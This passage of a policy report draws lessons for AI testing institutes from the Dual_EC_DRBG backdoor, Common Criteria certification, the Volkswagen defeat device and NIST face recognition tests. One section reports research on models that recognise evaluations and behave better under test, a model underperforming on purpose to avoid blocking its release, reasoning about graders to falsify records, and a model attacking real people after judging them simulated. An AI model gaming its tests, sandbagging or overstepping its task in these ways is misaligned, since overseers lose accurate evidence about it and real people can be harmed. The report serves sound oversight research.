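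By then Weeks had promised Congress an outside study of the bureau, and he also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine its work on AD-X2. Detlev Bronk, the Academy's president, refused to take on the battery study unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, on the unanimous advice of the bureau's Visiting Committee, a standing panel of outside scientists.

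The Academy's committee reported on 30 October. According to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953), it called the bureau's tests "excellent" and found the data adequate to support the view that AD-X2 was "without merit". It advised the bureau to do no more tests of the product, but a small trial continued on batteries already in service at the bureau. After ten and a half years, three treated cells had on average 3.5% of the capacity of three untreated ones.

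AD-X2 stayed on the market despite the Academy's verdict, and Ritchie kept his business. The Post Office had cancelled a fraud order against him in August, before the committee reported. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case in 1956, after a hearing examiner ruled that the testimony of satisfied users counterbalanced the scientific evidence. The bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. It also lost about 2,000 weapons staff, the people whose resignations the government had most reason to fear, when the department transferred them to the military in September 1953 on the advice of another outside committee.

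### A generator with unexplained constants

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that outsiders cannot predict. A *pseudorandom generator* calculates a long stream of such numbers from a secret starting number. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read most of what they protect.

In 2006 NIST published a standard that offered four methods of generating these numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a defined rule for adding points together. A computer can easily multiply a point by a large whole number, but working back from the result to that number is practically impossible.

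At each step the generator multiplies both constants by its current secret number, *s*. It derives its next secret number from *s* × P and its output from *s* × Q. This is safe as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose that the person who chose them picked a number *d* and set P equal to *d* × Q. That person could reconstruct *s* × Q from an output and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × P.

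This reveals the generator's next secret number, which is enough to predict every later output. The generator drops a small part of each output, but a computer can quickly try every possibility for the missing part. Cryptographers call this kind of hidden access a *trapdoor* or back door.

Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether someone knows *d*. The remedy is to choose the constants by a random procedure that others can check. NIST's standard required this for any alternative constants, but not for the NSA's. It also advised users to keep the NSA's constants, and products had to include them to pass NIST's validation.

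Most of the inside story comes from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which includes separate reports by the experts it consulted. They describe a series of missed warnings:

- In October 2004 NIST staff asked a contact at the company Cygnacom where the constants came from. The answer was that the NSA had said not to talk about it.
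- By 2005 members of the industry committee that was drafting a parallel standard knew that a trapdoor was possible.
- In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was not random enough to pass statistical tests. Dropping more of each output would have fixed this and, as researchers later realised, would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this.
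- In 2007 two cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible trapdoor at a major conference. NIST replied to a critical magazine column that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator.

More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG, and some versions of a software library from the company RSA used it by default. But few people relied on it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), because experts had long distrusted it.

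In September 2013 the press reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence technical standards. The mathematics of the trapdoor had been public for six years, but the documents added evidence about the NSA's intentions. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft revision and told users to switch to one of the other three methods. It published the final version in June 2015.

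### What the 2014 review found

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee to review how NIST develops its cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts from universities, industry and a standards organisation. They had only a few weeks and one full-day meeting. Nobody from the NSA attended the meeting, and the experts did not see NIST's original correspondence with the NSA.

They read the evidence differently. Ronald Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain that the NSA had built a trapdoor, and Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened the generator, but found many process failures. Bart Preneel of the University of Leuven called NIST negligent and said there was too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

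The reviewers largely agreed on why NIST had gone wrong. It had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, its staff were stretched, and they trusted colleagues from the NSA. Felten reports that, according to a NIST employee, the staff had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor when they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have one.

In July 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly and use public competitions where appropriate. The committee said NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee asked NIST's managers to seek changes wherever this requirement hindered independent work.

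Some of the individual experts went further. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, when NIST had only a handful. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of problems in any other standard. If the NSA refused to answer, he thought NIST should plan to replace every standard the NSA had helped write that lacked a proof of security acceptable to other cryptographers.

Before the review ended, NIST had hired an elliptic-curve specialist, written down its development process for the first time, and begun requiring each standard to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It also published the briefing documents it had prepared for the reviewers. NIST formally replied to the recommendations the following February (NIST 2015) and completed its written process in 2016. These steps make hidden influence harder, but NIST still depends on what the NSA chooses to disclose.

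### Why NIST still wanted the NSA's advice

The NSA employs more cryptographers than any other organisation in the world, and its secret knowledge has sometimes made public standards stronger. In the 1970s it influenced unexplained changes to the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, the government's first public cipher, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the changes protected against it. The NSA also corrected an early version of a widely used standard for checking that data has not changed, again without publishing its reasons. If NIST had refused all such help, it would probably have published weaker standards.

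But the NSA also supported shortening that cipher's key to 56 bits, which made it easier to break by trying every key. The agency had both strengthened and weakened the standard, and outsiders could not tell at the time which secret changes helped them. They faced the same problem with P and Q thirty years later. Even if the NSA had chosen those constants honestly, its refusal to explain them would have given foreign governments and companies a reason to avoid American standards.

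One defence of a trapdoor is that it does little harm if only the NSA can use it. Rivest replies that such a policy would need open democratic approval, which it would almost certainly not get. Felten adds that all the trapdoors people suspected in NIST's standards would also have exposed users to criminals or foreign intelligence services.

AI testers have similar reasons to consult security agencies, which may know far more than they do about cyberattacks and weapons. But the secrecy that protects test questions would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if an agency had distorted a test.

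### Which protections worked

Secure tenure protected no one in either case. The president could remove Astin at will, and Astin's predecessor had resigned in 1951 while under attack from the House Un-American Activities Committee, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. A fixed term would have made Astin harder to remove, but it would probably not have kept Dual_EC_DRBG out of the standard, because the known problem there was misplaced trust. Preneel could not, however, rule out pressure on NIST's staff.

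Expertise inside the bureau mattered more. Two specialists, one after the other, ran its battery research for 52 years, which helps explain why it could answer the MIT results so quickly. NIST had no comparable knowledge of elliptic curves when it adopted the NSA's generator. But even the best mathematician could not have worked out whether the NSA knew *d*, and outsiders had already explained the danger, so NIST also needed staff who were prepared to overrule a more expert agency.

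Outside review saved Astin's job because Weeks wanted the Academy's help and Bronk could withhold it. It also vindicated the bureau's data, which other scientists could examine. The 2014 review came eight years after NIST published the standard, and the reviewers could explain NIST's mistakes but not establish what the NSA knew.

Publication did little to protect the bureau's independence in 1953, because the Commerce Department could order it to stop publishing. Even the bureau's full account of its tests, *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), carried a notice that only the department could release it. That power matters again with the 2026 limits on publishing federal AI evaluations. With Dual_EC_DRBG, publication let outside cryptographers spot the danger long before the leaks, but NIST could acknowledge their objections and still proceed with the standard. Lipner recommended that NIST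 record every concern about a draft standard and resolve them all before issuing it.

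## Common Criteria: countries accepting each other's software security evaluations

In 1997 NIST and the NSA formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a programme in which private laboratories check the security of commercial products such as firewalls for government use. NIAP is the American branch of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations. By July 2025, 35 countries had joined an arrangement to recognise certificates issued under the standard, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025). These countries are trying to do for software what metrology institutes do for weights, but without a unit of measurement or a travelling standard.

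The Common Criteria grew out of separate standards in the United States (the Orange Book) and European countries (ITSEC). *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that governments merged the standards so that a vendor selling in several countries could have its evaluation recognised in all of them. The first version of the current recognition arrangement dates from May 2000. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), seventeen countries had schemes that issued certificates in 2021. Other members accept certificates but don't issue them.

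### How a firewall gets its certificate

Suppose an American company wants to sell version 5.1 of its firewall to governments. It first chooses one of nine commercial laboratories that NIST has accredited and NIAP has approved, then negotiates a price.

The company and the laboratory then choose a *protection profile*, a baseline set of security requirements for one type of product. A profile for network devices might require a firewall to encrypt administrators' connections and record failed logins. The company also writes a *security target*, which states the requirements the company claims its product meets and which parts of the product the laboratory will examine. For example, the company may exclude a firewall's remote-access function from the examination.

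Many certificates also state an *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), from 1 to 7. ISO, the international standards body, calls EAL1 "functionally tested" and EAL2 "structurally tested". Higher levels require more design documents, more analysis and more determined attempts to break in. The level describes how closely the evaluators examined the product, so a firewall at EAL4 may have fewer protective features than one at EAL2.

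The laboratory tests the firewall against the requirements, searches public records for known vulnerabilities and writes a report. NIAP, the *national scheme*, checks the report, issues the certificate and adds the firewall to its own list and the international one. A ministry in Japan can then rely on the certificate without paying for a second evaluation.

The certificate covers version 5.1, set up according to the published instructions, against the threats in the security target. A US government committee on national security systems has warned that being on the list does not by itself mean that a product is secure, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Being listed means that the product met the claims made for it, which can be modest. One version of Windows earned an EAL4 certificate on the assumption that its users were well managed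 and not hostile, which is not a safe assumption for a computer connected to the internet.

### Cost and scale

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of every certificate on the international list, reports that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The study counted 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. The United States usually archives a certificate after two years and other countries after five, so the number of active certificates understates how many old products are still in use.

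The delay has long been a complaint. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that an evaluation should take six months at most but commonly took 10 to 18, and that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved.

### Why governments narrowed recognition in 2014

Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, according to Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. A new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that the new arrangement covers evaluations against a *collaborative protection profile*, which experts from several countries write together. Members recognise other product certificates only up to EAL2, plus any checks on how the vendor repairs flaws.

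The main reason was that evaluations at the higher levels were hard to compare. At EAL4, evaluators study the product's design and some of its source code, then decide which attacks to try. Two competent laboratories can make different choices and reach different verdicts. The Common Criteria has no routine equivalent of a key comparison to reveal such disagreements. A collaborative profile reduces the problem because it comes with a supporting document that lists what evaluators should do for each requirement.

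To get this consistency, countries accepted a shallower form of recognition. Half of the active certificates are at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (2024), which means that many evaluations go deeper than the worldwide arrangement recognises. A smaller group of European countries kept recognising each other's higher-level evaluations of smartcards, which account for 32% of all certificates. They could do this because their laboratories worked on a narrow type of product and shared detailed guidance on how to attack it.

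Governments have also kept their most sensitive evaluations within their own countries. The arrangement lets a member refuse to accept another member's certificate if the product will protect classified information. A deep evaluation can require the source code and may reveal weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could use. A foreign agency might also certify a product whose flaws it wanted to exploit, a risk few governments could dismiss after Dual_EC_DRBG.

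American policy has become stricter. In 2006, according to GAO, any certificate under the international arrangement could satisfy the rule for buying commercial products for national security systems. The policy issued in February 2025 requires agencies to choose from NIAP's list, so a foreign certificate is not enough unless NIAP has also listed the product.

### A certificate that outlived its evidence

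NIAP's handling of two products from the company Ivanti shows how quickly an evaluation can go out of date. One product lets staff connect to a network remotely, and the other controls which users and devices may enter it. The DoD Office of Inspector General reconstructed the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known vulnerabilities |
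| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious vulnerabilities |
| 19 January 2024 | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, orders civilian agencies to act on them immediately |
| 6 February 2024 | The laboratory searches again and does limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed |
| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth vulnerability and starts replacing its patches, which attackers had evaded |
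| 23 February 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May 2024 | The inspector general tells NIAP about the problem |
| 30 July 2025 | Both products are still on NIAP's list |

The fifth vulnerability appeared in the 17 days between the laboratory's new search and the certificates. NIAP's staff did not know about it. They relied on the laboratory's statement that Ivanti had patched the flaws, and no rule required them to check for new ones before certifying.

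NSA officials said they had no policy for removing a product from the list when new vulnerabilities appeared. Yet under NIAP's own manual, its director would withdraw a certificate if conclusive evidence showed that a product no longer met its criteria. The list also did not tell buyers clearly which features the laboratory had tested, and NIAP did not require tests of a product's core features. By September 2025 the NSA had carried out one of the inspector general's six recommendations and agreed to four more, while one remained in dispute.

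### Patches and shared parts

Ivanti's patches illustrate a wider problem with software certificates. If our firewall company releases version 5.2 to fix a flaw in the certified version 5.1, customers have to choose between running the certified version and fixing the flaw.

The usual solution is a *maintenance update*, which extends a certificate to a slightly changed product without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 updates to products in which vulnerabilities had come to light after certification. One left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the part the laboratory had evaluated, but gave their reasons in reports the public cannot see.

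A single flaw can also affect many certificates, because certified products often contain other certified products. In 2017 researchers found that some Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys. On 20 June an Austrian company sent other EU countries a warning that named two affected products. Estonia's national identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, and the Estonian government did not realise from the warning that the cards were vulnerable too. It learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

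Janovsky and colleagues later traced the references between certificates and found more than 100 that depended on the chips behind the two named products. Estonia's card was not among them, so even a complete map of the certified chips would have missed it at first. To try to limit this kind of risk, the German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain of references every 18 months.

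### Does certification make products safer?

Nobody had measured this when GAO looked in 2006. Vendors, laboratories and agencies told its auditors that evaluations found flaws and improved how companies developed their products. These are real benefits, but the people reporting them had an interest in the programme.

Janovsky and colleagues matched certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 certified products. This is probably an undercount, because the method could match only 13% of certificates to a product in the database. They also left smartcards out of the main analysis because smartcard makers rarely report flaws. In the matched products, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification.

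Products at higher assurance levels had almost as many known vulnerabilities as those at lower levels, with a correlation of −0.02. Their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe, with a correlation of −0.28. Deeper evaluation may therefore help prevent the worst flaws, although the products at each level differ in other ways. The study had no matched group of uncertified products, so it cannot establish how many flaws certification prevented.

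The results may be weak partly because evaluators spend much of their effort on documents. The standard focuses on how a company develops its product, on the assumption that a good process will usually produce a secure product. At the highest levels it requires a mathematical proof about the product's specification, but not about the code that customers run. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation was "no worse than any other inspection process" but not cost-effective.

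Another weakness is that vendors choose and pay their laboratories. This creates a conflict of interest, which auditors of AI developers also face. A laboratory that finds too many problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. Accreditation and review by the national scheme are supposed to prevent this, but in the Ivanti case the scheme relied heavily on the laboratory's own account.

### The EU's attempt to repair the system

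The EU has answered several of these criticisms with its own version of the Common Criteria, called EUCC. EUCC has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces member states' national schemes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bans self-assessment and requires every evaluation to include independent functional testing and a search for vulnerabilities. Certificates normally last no more than five years, and the product on sale must be "strictly identical" to the certified one.

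Vendors still choose their laboratories, but the EU has added checks on the results. National authorities must review at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose at random, a certificate valid for five years would have a little under a one-in-five chance of being reviewed, but they are meant to concentrate on the riskier ones. Bodies that issue certificates at the higher of the scheme's two levels must also be assessed by foreign peers at least every five years. The assessors examine at least two of the body's product evaluations and usually visit in person.

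The treatment of patches is the most useful innovation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) classifies a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires a new evaluation. Applied strictly, this rule would penalize vendors for fixing flaws quickly. But a vendor can ask the laboratory to assess its patching procedure as part of the original evaluation. If a critical flaw appears later, the vendor may then release the patch immediately and must send it to the laboratory within five working days. The laboratory evaluates the patch while customers are using it.

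It is too early to know whether EUCC produces safer products, and it could complicate worldwide recognition. A country outside the EU that wants its certificates recognised under the scheme needs an agreement with the EU, an independent supervisory authority and effective penalties. EU members may keep their existing arrangements with other countries only for a limited period.

### What AI institutes could borrow

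An AI certificate, like the firewall's, would need to be limited to a named version, a stated configuration and a list of threats. The configuration would have to include the model's tools, its standing instructions and any filters that block dangerous answers.

It would also have to arrive much faster. At the pace Cisco complained about in 2006, and with Taylor's six-month release cycle for AI systems, a developer would release one to three newer models before the old one was certified. The EU's approach to patches is a better starting point. An AI institute could agree with a developer in advance which tests the developer must repeat after each update, and let the developer release an urgent safety fix while outside testers checked the new version.

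That approach works less well if nobody can tell a minor change from a major one. A firewall engineer can often show that new code affects only one part of the product. But further training can alter parameters throughout an AI model, and training meant to improve its answers about medicine might also weaken its refusals to help with cyberattacks. Testers would have to rerun the tests to find out, including those in areas the developer did not intend to change.

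The 2014 reform suggests that AI institutes should expect to share their simpler tests first. Several governments could agree on the tasks, tools and scoring for a basic test of hacking ability, then accept each other's results. They are less likely to share their best tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, since the questions may be secret. Europe's experience with smartcards offers some hope of deeper cooperation, but only among a small group whose members already trust one another and work on a narrow problem.

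The Common Criteria is least helpful for deciding what to test. Its evaluators mostly check whether a product provides the protections that the vendor claims. With an advanced AI model, governments often worry most about abilities that the developer never advertised and may not know about. A developer that wrote its own security target could leave those abilities out, as a firewall company can leave out remote access. Governments would therefore have to write the AI equivalent of a protection profile themselves and include the dangerous abilities they want testers to look for.

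Many AI models run on the developer's own computers, so customers cannot easily check that they are using the certified version. But the developer can repair or withdraw such a model for everyone at once, while a neglected firewall may run old software for years. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, because copies can then stay in use long after a government has withdrawn the model's certificate.

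## Diesel emissions approval: when the tested product recognises the test

European countries accepted each other's car approvals more fully than the Common Criteria members accepted each other's software certificates. One country's approval let a manufacturer sell a new model in every member state without a second test. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Many advanced AI models also detect when they are being tested, apparently without having been programmed to.

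### One approval for all of Europe

A new car model needed *type approval*, an authority's confirmation that a sample of the model met the legal requirements. Each EU country had an approval authority, and a manufacturer could apply to any of them, so an authority known for strictness could lose business to one in another country. The manufacturer also paid for the tests, which often took place in its own laboratory while a private testing company watched.

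In the emissions test, the car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle, for just under 20 minutes. The pattern repeated one short urban trip four times and ended with a faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. Instruments measured pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

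A fixed driving cycle makes results from different laboratories comparable. But the test measured a car's emissions only over that cycle, and the public breathed what the car emitted in the street.

The cycle was also easy for an engine's computer to recognise, because it was public and never varied. When a car is tested on rollers, its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software used the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the American version of the test. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them at other times. European law already banned such *defeat devices*, with exceptions for protecting the engine, but the authorities had no good way to find them.

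### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how European diesels performed on American roads. West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the work and received about $69,000.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with a portable emissions measurement system, the Horiba OBS-2200, which analyses exhaust as the car moves. The five test routes covered highways, city streets and mountain roads around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and another 5 to 20 times. The third generally met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain route. The first two cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's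 *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The same two Volkswagens also went through the American laboratory cycle at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, and both passed easily. The worst car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit, and roughly 30 to 70 times that amount on the road. Without the laboratory results, the high road readings might have meant only that real driving is harder on an engine than the official cycle. The team also compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's to guard against a faulty instrument.

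The report did not accuse anyone of cheating and warned against generalising from three cars. During a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the second Volkswagen met the emissions limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, so a short highway test could have missed the problem.

### How Volkswagen came to admit it

After the report appeared in May 2014, CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update.

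CARB tested updated cars and still found too much NOx on the road. Its engineers then changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the official cycle, and emissions rose as the run went on. The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company could explain the results. Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device on 3 September 2015, and the EPA made this public on 18 September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat software. CAFEE credits CARB with continuing the work.

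### Four weaknesses and their repairs

| Weakness in Europe before 2015 | Later reform |
|---|---|
| The test was the same every time | Since September 2017, new models must also pass a test on public roads with portable equipment |
| Approval authorities competed for manufacturers' business | Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, has the European Commission assess national authorities and tightens checks on testing companies |
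| Authorities did little testing after approval | The regulation requires each country to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there the year before |
| Other countries could test an approved car but had little power to act on the result | They can now restrict a car that fails, and the Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle |

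The predictable test seems to have mattered most, since the cars also passed in the United States, which had no competing national authorities. The other three weaknesses help explain why Europe did not catch the deception on its own.

Europe had evidence. By October 2014, the ICCT had gathered road data from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips (ICCT 2014). All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a Commission working group that was already preparing a road test. But no European authority had forced Volkswagen to explain itself.

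In 2016, Germany reported that some Fiat models appeared to cut their pollution controls after about 22 minutes, just after the official test would have ended. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the complaint, and Germany could not withdraw another country's approval.

The reforms have limits, and manufacturers can still choose which authority approves their vehicles. A country that registers two million vehicles a year has to test only 50, and only a fifth of those tests must cover emissions. The road test limits temperature, altitude and driving style, and at first it allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. From 2020 the allowance fell to about 1.4 times the limit, and officials justified the remaining margin by the measurement uncertainty of the portable equipment.

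### AI models that notice a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Testers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, or in its internal activity. They can also show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure does not show how often the model acted on that thought. It also appears in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

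Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice. According to cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

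OpenAI's models pose the same problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

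The rates have not risen steadily. Apollo found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade site Forkast. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have written down its suspicions less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Agents in the AI institutes' joint tests have also remarked on simulated settings.

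### What changes when a model notices

The result most like Volkswagen's comes from a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and these figures cover only one task.

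Safety tests can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that wrongly treats a test as rewarding task completion might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary use.

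A model may also have a reason to score badly. In one test for deliberate underperformance, OpenAI researchers told the o3 model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the finished model took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples. A low score on a government test for dangerous abilities might therefore reflect deliberate underperformance as well as the model's limits.

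None of these experiments shows a model that passes its safety tests and then routinely misbehaves in use, as the Volkswagens did. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model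 says it believed it was in a simulation.

### A programmed switch and a learned habit

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test, and investigators could find it. An AI model can instead develop evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, during training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about how a task will be graded often helps a model earn a high score, so training may reinforce the habit.

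This makes the problem harder to fix. A court can punish a company for a defeat device, and engineers can delete it, but training a model not to mention tests may only hide that it recognises them. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave o3 an incentive to falsify records, reasoning about graders and overseers fell from 54.9% of samples at an earlier stage of training to 2.7% at release. The rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

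A developer could still do what Volkswagen did and deliberately prepare a special version for the test. In April 2025 Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and had not released. Rules requiring the tested version to match the released one would address this, but they would not help if the released model itself had learned to recognise tests.

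### Which remedies carry over

As well as changing the questions, testers need settings that resemble ordinary use, so that an AI test does not look artificial. AISI has built a tool that simulates such settings. OpenAI instead replays real conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write its own. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 recognised almost all of the conventional tests but labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, close to the 5.4% it labelled in real use.

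OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service handling a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 5,000 times daily. The worst dangers may be much rarer. Because testers cannot wait for these to turn up in ordinary conversations, they still need artificial tests, which models may recognise.

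Observing a model in use is the closest equivalent of the road test, but it is harder for outsiders to do. The West Virginia team needed three cars, portable instruments and public roads. AI researchers can buy access to a model, but the developer holds most records of how other people use it. When OpenAI tried its replay method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using its own recent data. An outside tester could therefore learn something useful from public data, though less than the company could from its own.

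Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. An AI institute could ask every developer for the same comparison and check some of the underlying records itself. Publishing a gap might embarrass a company, but American regulators got their answer from Volkswagen by withholding approval of the next year's cars, a power most AI institutes don't have.

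## NIST's face recognition tests

NIST tests face recognition software on photographs that developers never see. This makes it much harder for them to prepare their software for the test, as Volkswagen could prepare its cars for an emissions test that it knew in advance. NIST has run these tests for more than 20 years, and in July 2026 it launched a programme that applies the same method to newer AI models.

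### Testing software without opening it

NIST came to face recognition through policing and border control. It had helped the FBI automate fingerprint matching since the 1960s, and after the September 2001 attacks Congress told it to develop a standard for checking the identities of visa applicants. Its face tests were long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. They are now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and a separate programme covers tasks such as estimating someone's age, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

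To take part, a developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to a standard interface and sends NIST an encrypted copy, but keeps its methods secret. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of the tests. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that it keeps secret, most of them from government files, and publishes the scores under each developer's name.

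NIST hides its test photographs, but a developer who could submit a new version every day could still gradually fit its software to them by keeping each change that raised the score. NIST therefore generally limits developers to one submission every four months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

NIST measures the software, and the buyer decides whether it is good enough. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist who works on the tests, points out in the slides *Face Recognition* that the scores are not certificates.

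### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a *threshold* set by the user, the software reports that the photographs show the same person.

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly calls a match. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people, and tries three thresholds:

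| Threshold | Missed matches | False non-match rate | False matches | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
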